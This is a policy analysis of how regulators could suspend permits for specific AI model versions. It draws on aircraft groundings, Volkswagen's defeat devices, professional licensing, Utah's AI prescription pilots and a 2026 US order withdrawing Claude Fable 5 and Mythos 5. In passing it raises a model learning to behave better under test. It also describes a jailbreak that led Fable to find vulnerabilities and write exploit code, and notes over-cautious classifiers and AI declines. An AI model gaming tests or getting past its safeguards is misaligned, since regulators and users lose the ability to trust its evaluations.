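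The FAA approved the amended design on 17 November 2020 and rescinded the grounding the next day, about 20 months after it began. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020) sets out separate conditions for returning to service. New aircraft had to match the amended design, and existing US aircraft had to be repaired before they could fly again. Foreign aircraft could return to US airspace if their own authorities required the amended design or something at least as safe.

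In November 2025, after an MD-11 lost an engine and pylon and crashed, the FAA used an airworthiness directive to ground a whole family of aircraft. AVweb's *FAA Expands MD-11 Grounding to DC-10 and MD-10* reports that the FAA first grounded the MD-11, then added the older DC-10 and MD-10 because their pylons were structurally similar, although investigators had not yet found the cause. Airways' *FAA Grounds MD-11, DC-10, MD-10* quotes the FAA as considering the unsafe condition likely in "other products of the same type design".

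### How an old certificate can hide a new hazard

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and in 2017 it approved the MAX as an amendment to that certificate. Section 21.101 of the federal aviation regulations, the US rule on changed products, allows this. By default, the manufacturer must show that the change and every area it affects meet the safety standards in force when the manufacturer applies for approval. Parts that the change does not affect can stay under the older standards.

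Even for the affected parts, the manufacturer may use older standards if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, that newer standards would not materially improve safety, or that meeting them would be impractical. A change is automatically significant if the product does not retain its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its original certification no longer hold. Under section 21.19, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate if the change is so extensive that the FAA must investigate the product almost from scratch.

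The rule is sensible in that a part with decades of safe service may need less testing than a new one. But it directs attention to the list of changes, and a change can create a hazard by interacting with the rest of the design. Boeing gave the MAX larger engines and mounted them further forward and higher, which altered how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Regulations require that pilots have to pull harder on the control column as the nose angle increases, so Boeing added MCAS to meet that requirement. The software also made it possible for a false reading from one sensor to push the nose down.

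The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA set up after the crashes, concluded in 2019 that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete and integrated function. Boeing had given MCAS more power during development and left it out of the pilots' manual. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA staff who decided what training airlines would need.

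A new type certificate might not have prevented the crashes, because a full review also depends on what the manufacturer discloses, but it would probably have made it harder to present MCAS as a minor addition to a familiar aircraft. An AI developer could have a similar incentive to describe a new version as an update, especially if updates kept the old permit.

### A certificate that never covered the cars

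US emissions law deals differently with a product that does not match its paperwork. A manufacturer needs a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a new car, and the certificate covers only cars built as the application describes them in all material respects.

For model years 2009 through 2015, Volkswagen sold roughly half a million diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had not disclosed this software, which regulators call a defeat device, in its applications for approval.

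In September 2015 the EPA alleged that the certificates had therefore never covered these cars and that each sale was unlawful, so it didn't need to suspend the certificates first. Owners could keep driving, and under a 2016 settlement Volkswagen had to offer to buy the cars back or, where regulators approved a repair, fix them. The rule penalized the company without suddenly taking half a million cars off the road.

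The certificates did not help anyone find the fraud. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the excess emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads. Volkswagen offered innocent explanations and a recall that achieved little. It admitted the truth only after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an adequate explanation.

A version permit could use the same principle and cover a model only as the developer described it. If the developer had secretly trained the model to behave better under test, its sales would have been unlawful from the start. The principle is harder to apply if the model learns to recognize tests without anyone intending it, because the developer might not know, whereas Volkswagen's engineers knew what they had left out of the application. The drafter would have to decide whether a behaviour unknown to the developer also takes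 the model outside its permit.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has passed a law that combines a design licence with a power to suspend it quickly. Section 3 of the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) allows the transport secretary to authorize identified vehicles or every vehicle of a described type. The transport secretary must word the description so that the safety assessment applies equally to any vehicle of that type. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) suggest individual authorization for a bespoke vehicle in a niche market, and type authorization for a mass-market design with identical self-driving features in every vehicle.

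This authorization is separate from type approval, which checks a vehicle against technical standards so that its owner can register it. Authorization determines whether the vehicle legally counts as self-driving. If it does, responsibility for how it drives passes from the person in the driving seat to a company called the authorised self-driving entity. If the authorization is suspended, the car can therefore stay on the road with a human driver.

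Under section 8, the minister may vary, suspend or withdraw an authorization without the company's agreement on any of three "unilateral grounds":

- the vehicle does not meet, or has not met, an authorization requirement
- the vehicle has committed a traffic infraction
- the vehicle can no longer drive itself safely and legally in all the places and circumstances that the authorization covers

One infraction is enough for the second ground, and infractions include anything for which a human driver would owe a penalty charge. Yet a vehicle passes the self-driving test if its risk of committing infractions is "acceptably low", so Parliament expected some. The low trigger gives the minister the power to act and leaves the judgment about seriousness for later. This avoids arguments about whether a threshold has been reached, but a company cannot tell in advance which infraction will make it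 lose its authorization.

The minister may also suspend an authorization if they suspect that one of the grounds exists and propose to investigate. The suspension must end when the investigation does, except for any time needed to act on the result. The FAA did something close to this with the DC-10 and the MAX, but the British version ties the suspension to an investigation from the start.

Schedule 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the minister to give notice and reasons, and to consider the company's response before acting. In urgent cases the minister can suspend an authorization first and consider the response as soon as reasonably practicable, but this exception does not apply to permanent withdrawal.

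The company can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal. It may argue that the failure or infraction did not happen, that the minister relied on a mistaken fact, that the decision was unreasonable, or that the procedure was wrong. If the minister acted only on suspicion, the company can argue only the last two. The tribunal can undo the decision or send it back with a deadline. The minister can also suspend an authorization by publishing a notice if the responsible company no longer exists, which could matter for an AI model still in use after its developer has closed.

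Sections 12 and 13 provide for a separate licence for companies that operate vehicles with nobody in charge on board. These operators must detect and respond to problems during journeys, and the regulations must aim to ensure that they are reputable, financially sound and competent. The minister could therefore act against a careless operator without stopping others that use the same type of vehicle.

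Most of this is not yet in force. In September 2025 the official text marked the suspension and appeal procedure as prospective. The government planned to implement the act in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* (2025). The minister cannot authorize any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect. In 2025 the government consulted on those principles and on permits for automated passenger services.

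A wider call for evidence, which ran until 5 March 2026, asked questions rather than setting out a finished scheme. *Shifting gears* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the questions included how to define the self-driving test, whether evidence from type approval should count towards authorization, and how companies should keep vehicles compliant over time. The call also asked what operators must prove to get a licence and how to regulate remote driving.

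### What carries over to AI models

A flaw in a model version, like a flaw in an aircraft design, recurs in every copy. The case for acting on the whole design is stronger for software in one respect. DC-10s aged differently and passed through different workshops, so only some had cracks, but copies of the same weights are identical. If the ibuprofen error comes from Tern-2's weights, a regulator can know that every copy has it without inspecting every server.

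The exceptions in the MAX order would also work well for AI models. A regulator could let a model finish a task that would be dangerous to abandon halfway, and let engineers keep running the model privately to find the fault and test a repair.

Airlines still wanted the 737 MAX after its 20-month grounding, but an AI developer may release several versions in that time. Even a temporary suspension could therefore outlast the product's commercial life, and the developer might abandon the suspended version without ever showing what had gone wrong.

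AI models have no good equivalent of physical inspection either. A mechanic could find a crack in a DC-10 pylon and replace the part, and Boeing's engineers could trace the MAX's nose-down command to one sensor and require a second. Nobody can yet find the cause of a wrong answer as reliably by examining a model's weights. A regulator would have to test a sample of the model's answers, and a perfect score would not rule out the same mistake when a customer words the question differently.

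## What do professional and driving licences show about suspending a right to practise?

A medical board judges a doctor's conduct, limits what the doctor may do while doubts remain, and checks the results. This is closer to what a regulator could do with an AI model than aircraft inspection, which can find a faulty part. Doctors, drivers and racehorse trainers have gone to court over suspensions, so US law on how quickly a government may withdraw a licence is fairly well developed.

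### From complaint to reinstatement

Suppose a patient complains that a doctor keeps prescribing drugs that interact dangerously. In a typical US state, the medical board's staff first check whether the complaint falls within the board's powers. Investigators then collect records and usually ask another doctor in the same specialty whether the care met the accepted standard. If the evidence suggests immediate danger, the board can order a summary suspension, which takes effect before any hearing. Otherwise the doctor normally keeps practising while the case continues.

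Many cases end in a negotiated order. If the two sides can't agree, the doctor gets a formal hearing, and the board can then dismiss the case, reprimand the doctor, or suspend or revoke the licence. It can also impose probation, which lets the doctor keep working under conditions such as a course on prescribing, random drug tests, or a colleague's monthly review of a sample of patient charts. A doctor who wants a revoked licence back has to persuade the board that practising again would be safe.

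The evidence on whether this protects patients is mixed. Grant and Alfred (2007), in *Sanctions and Recidivism*, found that about a fifth of US physicians who received a medium or severe sanction in 1994–98 were sanctioned again in 1999–2002, compared with fewer than 1 percent of other physicians. The sanctioned doctors were already a riskier group, and boards may have watched them more closely afterwards, so this does not show that discipline fails. But it is a reason not to treat a completed course as proof that the problem is gone.

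Close monitoring has a better record, at least for addiction. McLellan and colleagues (2008) followed physicians in 16 state programmes that combined treatment with years of drug testing. Of 802 physicians whose outcomes were known, 647 completed treatment and returned to supervised practice. Tests detected alcohol or drug misuse in 19 percent of those 647 over five years. The study had no comparison group, and the physicians had a great deal to lose, so the results may not apply to other kinds of misconduct.

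### How small violations add up

Driver licensing deals with far more people than professional licensing, and mostly with minor violations. California gives one point for most moving violations and two for serious ones such as drunk driving. It presumes that a driver with four points in 12 months, six in 24 months or eight in 36 months is a negligent operator, and can then suspend the licence. If the driver asks for a hearing, the state must consider how much they drive, because people who drive more have more chances to break a rule.

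A points system for AI would need a similar adjustment for a heavily used model such as Tern-2, the invented model from the ibuprofen example. The regulator would also have to decide what counts as one violation. Ten customers who receive the same wrong answer have all met a single fault, whereas ten speeding tickets record separate offences. The number of customers affected gives some idea of the harm, but the number of separate faults, and how long each went uncorrected, is a better guide to how carefully Tern works. Points based on those faults and delays would belong on the company's record.

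Points systems seem to reduce crashes for a while. *Driving Licenses Based on Points Systems* (Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño, 2012) pooled studies from around the world and found that crashes, deaths and injuries fell by 15 to 20 percent when a country introduced points, but that the effect wore off in under 18 months. Redelmeier, Tibshirani and Evans (2003) found a similar pattern in individual drivers in Ontario. A driver's risk of a fatal crash was about 35 percent lower in the month after a traffic conviction than in a comparable month without one, and the benefit disappeared within a few months.

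Suspension is one of the more effective measures for drivers with bad records. Masten and Peck (2004), in *Problem Driver Remediation*, combined 35 studies and found that suspending or revoking a licence reduced crashes by 17 percent and violations by 21 percent. Sending drivers educational material made no measurable difference.

Some of that reduction comes from keeping people off the road, and some from drivers taking more care because they fear losing their licence. Only the first effect would work directly on a model, since nine points on its permit would not make Tern-2 answer more carefully. The threat of suspension would have to influence Tern's managers, who decide how much to test and how quickly to fix a fault. However, many suspended drivers keep driving, whereas Tern can cut off every customer of a model that runs only on its own servers.

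### How soon must the hearing come?

The US Constitution forbids the government to take property without due process of law. Companies have this protection too, and a licence can count as property once the government has granted it. What process the holder is due, and whether it must come before the suspension, depends on a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a man's disability benefits before giving him a full hearing. Courts weigh:

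- the private interest that the government's action affects
- the risk that the existing procedure will lead to a mistake, and how much additional safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost and burden of those safeguards

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) apply the test to AI licensing and expect the private interest to be mainly the commercial value of the restricted model. They also rely heavily on *Bell v. Burson* (1971), an earlier case about a Georgia clergyman who drove between three rural communities for his work. A child rode her bicycle into the side of his car, and her parents claimed $5,000. Because he was uninsured, Georgia would suspend his licence unless he put up security for the claim, and it refused to consider whether the accident was his fault. The Supreme Court held that the state first had to give him a hearing on whether there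 was a reasonable possibility that he would be found liable.

Mark and Scher conclude from *Bell* that an AI company may be entitled to a hearing on its level of fault before it loses a licence, unless the danger is urgent. Later cases give regulators more freedom than this conclusion suggests.

In *Dixon v. Love* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed Illinois to revoke a truck driver's licence for repeated traffic convictions without first holding a hearing. Courts had already convicted him of each offence, so the state mainly had to apply its rules to his record, and he could have a full hearing afterwards. The Court also considered a driving licence less vital than the welfare payments at issue in an earlier case.

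*Mackey v. Montrym* (1979) extended suspension without a prior hearing to cases where no court had yet established the facts. Massachusetts suspended the licences of drivers who refused a breath test after an arrest for drunk driving for 90 days. The Supreme Court upheld the law because the officer had witnessed the refusal, the driver could get a hearing as soon as he surrendered his licence, and the state had a strong interest in removing drunk drivers from the road.

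The Court decided *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) on the same day. New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after a test found a stimulant in one of his horses. The trainer said he had not drugged it. The Court accepted that the test result was enough for a temporary suspension before a hearing. But it found the procedure unconstitutional because state law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards, so he could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it.

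### Notice and a chance to comply

If the regulator is a federal agency, it must also follow section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act. Before starting proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence, the agency must normally give the holder written notice of the facts that may justify the action and an opportunity to "demonstrate or achieve compliance" with the law. The act's definition of a licence includes permits, approvals and registrations, so renaming a version permit would not avoid the rule.

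An agency can skip this step if the violation was wilful, or if public health, interest or safety requires faster action. Courts have treated both deliberate violations and careless disregard of a legal requirement as wilful. A developer that hid incident reports would probably lose its second chance, as Cruise would have struggled to claim one after showing officials an incomplete video.

Section 558(c) also affects Mark and Scher's suggestion that AI licences should lapse unless renewed, so that no company acquires an indefinite entitlement. Under it, if a licence covers a continuing activity and the holder applies for renewal in time, the licence does not expire until the agency has decided. An agency backlog could therefore keep an old licence in force for months.

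### Suspending Tern-2 lawfully

Suppose a federal agency has licensed Tern-2 and learns that it gives wrong answers about ibuprofen and warfarin. In an ordinary case, the agency would send Tern the questions, the answers and the version identifier, and give it time to correct the answers or show that they were right. A new filter might be enough. If Tern did not fix the problem, the agency could start formal proceedings.

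With customers already in hospital, the agency could argue that public safety required an immediate suspension. Its case would be strongest if it had asked Tern-2 the same question several hundred times and recorded how often the answer was dangerous. Tern could repeat the test, so the risk of a factual mistake would be low, as it was with the convictions in *Dixon* and the laboratory result in *Barry*. A newspaper report of one bad answer would be much weaker evidence.

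Establishing fault would be harder. If the pharmacy chain's own instructions caused the answer, suspending Tern-2 would be like taking the clergyman's licence without asking who caused the accident. The agency should at least test the model without the chain's instructions before suspending it for everyone. The test might take an afternoon, so skipping it would be hard to justify.

Mark and Scher think courts would probably let a government end a model's licence in an emergency without a prior hearing. They point out that the Supreme Court has allowed officials to seize diseased food without one, and they consider uncontrollable AI far more dangerous. The comparison only works once there is evidence against a particular model, as there was against particular food. A general fear of advanced AI would not show that Tern-2 was an imminent danger.

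Tern would need a prompt hearing after an immediate suspension. The Supreme Court has not set a deadline in days, but California's driverless-car rules allow 21 days after a written request. Even if Tern won, a slow hearing could use up much of Tern-2's short commercial life, which strengthens the private interest in the *Mathews* test. But Tern would have more business left than a doctor who can no longer practise at all, because it could still sell Tern-1 and Tern-3.

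The bank and the furniture shop would also lose their assistants, but they would probably have no constitutional right to a hearing of their own. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that residents of a nursing home had no such right when the government withdrew the home's certification for public funding, even though they might have to move. A statute could still give a model's business customers notice or time to switch.

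### Giving the licence to the AI

Some proposals would license clinical AI much as states license doctors. Blumenthal and Patel (2024), in *The Regulation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence*, argue that medical device rules suit products with a fixed purpose, while a general-purpose model can answer almost any medical question. They suggest borrowing from how society regulates clinicians, with training, testing and supervised practice. Bressman and colleagues (2025) explore a similar idea in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*.

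The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which Representative David Schweikert introduced that January, would let AI qualify under federal law as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. The state would have to authorize the AI to prescribe the drug, and the FDA would have to approve, clear or authorize the technology. The bill has no procedure for suspending an AI prescriber, but since the AI would need both permissions, either the state or the FDA could presumably stop it from prescribing by withdrawing its permission.

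State licensing laws mostly assume that the licence holder is human. The law firm Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* reports that some states have passed laws to keep licences for humans, but Utah is considering licensing AI. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, lists "Physician Licensure" as one of four possible long-term models. Under this model, the FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the state's professional licensing division would handle enforcement afterwards.

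### Utah's prescription pilot

For now, Utah uses a temporary waiver instead of a licence. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with other regulators to waive specific state rules for one company while it gathers evidence. According to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

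Doctronic was the first company to get such a waiver for prescriptions. Its AI system asks patients about side effects, allergies and other medicines, then decides whether to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The approved list has 191 drugs, including ibuprofen and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, so a missed interaction like the one in the Tern-2 example could matter here too.

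The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft", divides the pilot into three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician had to review each renewal before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians would review every decision afterwards, and in the third phase they would check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. This is much like probation with a practice monitor, except that Doctronic's system is supervised from the start rather than after misconduct.

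Utah has since made the first phase stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance, and the office must still approve the move. Utah also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list.

The agreement has no procedure for suspension and reinstatement. If Doctronic breaks its obligations, the office can ask it for a plan, and the agreement becomes void if the plan is inadequate. Either side can also end the agreement at any time for any reason, and the ordinary rules would then apply to Doctronic again. Under the statute as published by FindLaw, a participant has no expectation of "a property right or license", which seems designed to avoid the hearings that due process would otherwise require. Mark and Scher explain that someone who claims a due process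 violation must have a legitimate entitlement at stake. They cite a 1972 case in which a lecturer had no right to a hearing when a university let a one-year contract expire.

Utah's newer agreements come closer to an automatic suspension. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also supervises pilots in which AI can diagnose and treat a few conditions, such as mild acne. In these pilots, a severe adverse event or critical system failure triggers an immediate pause in autonomous operation and must be reported to regulators within 24 hours. The pause takes effect without proof that the AI was at fault. Patients keep the service, and physicians resume reviewing every case.

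The dispute over Doctronic was about who could order a suspension. On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the program to be "immediately suspended pending further discussion". The board objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and argued that each prescription renewal requires a fresh clinical judgment. Eleven of its 14 members signed the statement.

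The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that the board had only an advisory role. That review made refusing reasonable during the first phase. But the board, which had the most experience of judging doctors, had no power to stop an AI system from doing part of a doctor's job.

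The early results are encouraging but limited. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases in the first five months. The first reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, and at least one of two reviewers found renewal appropriate in 97 percent. Physicians thought the AI was too cautious in 31 percent of the cases where it declined to renew. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review.

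Utah's second prescription agreement, with Legion, is stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion's AI must agree with physicians more than 98 percent of the time over its first 250 requests and more than 99 percent over the next 1,000. Doctronic's 97 percent would meet neither threshold. Doctronic's agreement lists the rates to measure but sets no passing score, so the decision to advance or halt it depends much more on the office's judgment.

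None of this is tied to a specific model version. The agreement covers Doctronic's "artificial intelligence technology", and the company's plan includes feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That change might help patients whom the system turns away unnecessarily, but the 91 percent figure would then describe an earlier version. A version permit would require Doctronic to say which results came from which version.

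It is also unclear who would answer for a mistake. The office says in its published answers that a licensed physician is responsible for each renewal and that the usual licensing standards still apply. Yet under the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division gives up enforcement against a physician who relies on the AI, is only the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. The patient can still sue, but the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided whether the company would carry the responsibility that a signing doctor normally has.

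Doctronic's first year was due to end in October 2026, and the office had to decide whether to extend it. On 9 October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots, alongside Legion, Nolla and August AI. By then two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had joined the experiment.

### One doctor, many copies

A suspended doctor can't return to practice under a new identity. In the United States, medical boards report disciplinary actions to a national data bank that hospitals must check, so the record follows the doctor to a new employer or state. If a company replaced a suspended model version, Tern-2, with a new one, Tern-3, the new version would inherit the old one's record only if the regulator kept a record on the company.

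Licensing the people who build AI would put their careers at stake, but Hadley (2022), in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, finds little promise in the idea. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, but few other states showed interest, and the national exam ended in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it. Hadley also notes that an AI failure can rarely be traced to one team member. Hundreds of people may have shaped a model's answer about ibuprofen, whereas a surgeon usually knows which operation was theirs.

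Retraining also has more predictable effects on a doctor than on a model. A doctor who takes a course on prescribing opioids keeps the rest of their medical knowledge, so a board can reasonably assume that they have not become worse at treating asthma. Further training can change a model's answers on subjects the developer never meant to affect, so a regulator would have to test much more than whether the original fault was fixed.

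Suspending a model also affects far more people at once. When a board suspends one doctor, colleagues can usually take on the patients. If every pharmacy in a state relied on Tern-2, all of them would lose it at the same time, so officials might hesitate to suspend it. Returning every case to human review, as Utah's newer agreements require, would avoid a sudden loss of service only if enough physicians were available.

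A suspended model can be tested more thoroughly than a suspended doctor before it is reinstated. A board that returns a doctor's licence has to learn from how real patients fare whether the decision was right. A regulator could put 10,000 questions about drug interactions to a repaired model before any patient relied on it, then have pharmacists check the most important answers.

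## What happened when the United States cut off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both from all users that night, and public access to Fable resumed on 1 July. The order did not involve a permit, but it is the closest precedent for suspending a specific version of an AI model, because it named two models and left the company's others available.

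### One model in two products

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model but differ in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which makes it useful to both defenders and attackers of computer networks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was for general use, and its classifiers passed requests touching on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, as Perez describes. Fable and Mythos therefore appear to be two deployed systems built on one model version.

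When Anthropic launched Fable, it warned that people would probably find some jailbreaks, meaning techniques that get past a model's safeguards. It had therefore set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so someone who tricked a classifier slightly might get only an answer that Anthropic had withheld as a precaution. Nobody had reported a universal jailbreak for Fable, which is the most serious kind because it opens up a whole class of harmful abilities.

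### From a phone call to a shutdown

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from sources on both sides. On the night of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak. At least five other companies called with concerns. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not explain.

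The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

The government did not publish the order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, but reporters obtained copies. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main requirement. "Until further notice", Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before exporting "the Mythos or Fable models" to any country or any foreign person. Lutnick explained how to apply and threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

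The ban applied to foreign nationals inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* explains that giving a foreign national access to controlled technology on US soil counts as an export to that person's home country. A French engineer in San Francisco would need a licence, just like a customer in Paris. The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

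Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted all access revoked and used export controls because they knew Anthropic could comply no other way. The 90-minute demand supports this argument, because the government had asked for a complete withdrawal before it turned to a rule about foreigners. A regulator with the power to suspend a model could have ordered the withdrawal directly and defended it as such.

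### An export order for something nobody exports

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows Commerce to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows it to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that an export-control expert told Reuters Commerce had never used the emerging-technology power before.

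Neither fit the case well. Customers used the models remotely and never received the weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had told companies that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The military-intelligence rule applies to particular countries, yet Lutnick used it to require licences for every foreign person, including citizens of US allies. Mayer Brown calls that unprecedented.

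No court has decided whether the order was lawful, because the only known challenge ended when access returned. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026) announced a rule on remote access but described it as covering advanced chips and servers.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

The government's concern was reasonable in principle. Fable and Mythos share a model, so anyone who completely defeats Fable's safeguards has the abilities that Anthropic reserved for selected defenders. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, made this argument in a public post, which is paraphrased in The AI Corner's *The US government switched off Anthropic’s most powerful model*. Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined.

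Officials also had an earlier grievance. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that a couple of weeks before, the White House had threatened export controls after learning that a foreign organization with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. In the same article, a source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked the access without needing a threat, and denied that it had refused to deal with Amazon's finding. A senior official nevertheless blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

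Anthropic objected that the finding was narrow. Amazon's researchers had led Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. If those results are right, an attacker could still get everything in the report from other models after Fable was withdrawn.

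Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

After the order, government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested both the original and improved safeguards on Fable. Anthropic reports that the researchers considered both versions extraordinarily strong. If that summary is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with an emergency. The public evidence suggests the bypass was too minor to justify a worldwide withdrawal, though the government may have known of something worse that it did not disclose.

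The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus said Anthropic was partly to blame for the alarm. The company had presented Mythos as too dangerous for general release. Girnus said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

### Licensing without rules

Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. It also warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, no leading developer could release a model, because every safeguard in use has some weakness of that kind.

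Transformer accepted that dangerous models probably need government oversight but called this version of it arbitrary, because there had been no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for danger. An administration official told Axios that models at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, and that others fell below that bar. But the official did not say how to measure that level, so another developer could not have checked its own model against it.

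Four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for the missing rules. Their letter of 18 June, published as Rep. Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), included questions about:

- the technical evaluations behind the decision, and who had prepared them
- whether other available models had the same abilities, and whether Commerce had judged them by the same standard
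- whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem
- what criteria Commerce would use to lift the order, and who would decide

A permit system would need to answer all of these questions before its first suspension. Publishing the answers would also help protect the regulator from suspicions of retaliation. Anthropic had already clashed with the administration over military uses of its models, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk, so some observers saw the June order as further punishment. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated, but outsiders had little way to check this because there was no published standard to compare the order against.

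### The way back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and talks continued almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organizations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the exemption covered the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies got access, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

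Lutnick's second letter did not mention Fable, so Mythos, the system with fewer safeguards, came back first, because the government could choose who used it. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that Lutnick also reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on its own services the next day, and said access through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms would follow as quickly as possible. It continued to coordinate with the government on offering Mythos to more partners, although it no longer needed a licence.

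In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier with the government's help. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and Fable's users then get an answer from the older Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. The 99 percent figure applies to one known technique, so a regulator can't infer from it how the classifier would perform against the next one.

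Anthropic has not described any change to the model's weights. The repair was therefore the kind that even a strict version permit would allow.

Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to unreleased models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes. It promised staff and computing power for joint research, and agreed to work on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

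Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's finding would probably have scored low on the first criterion, because many other models could do the same thing.

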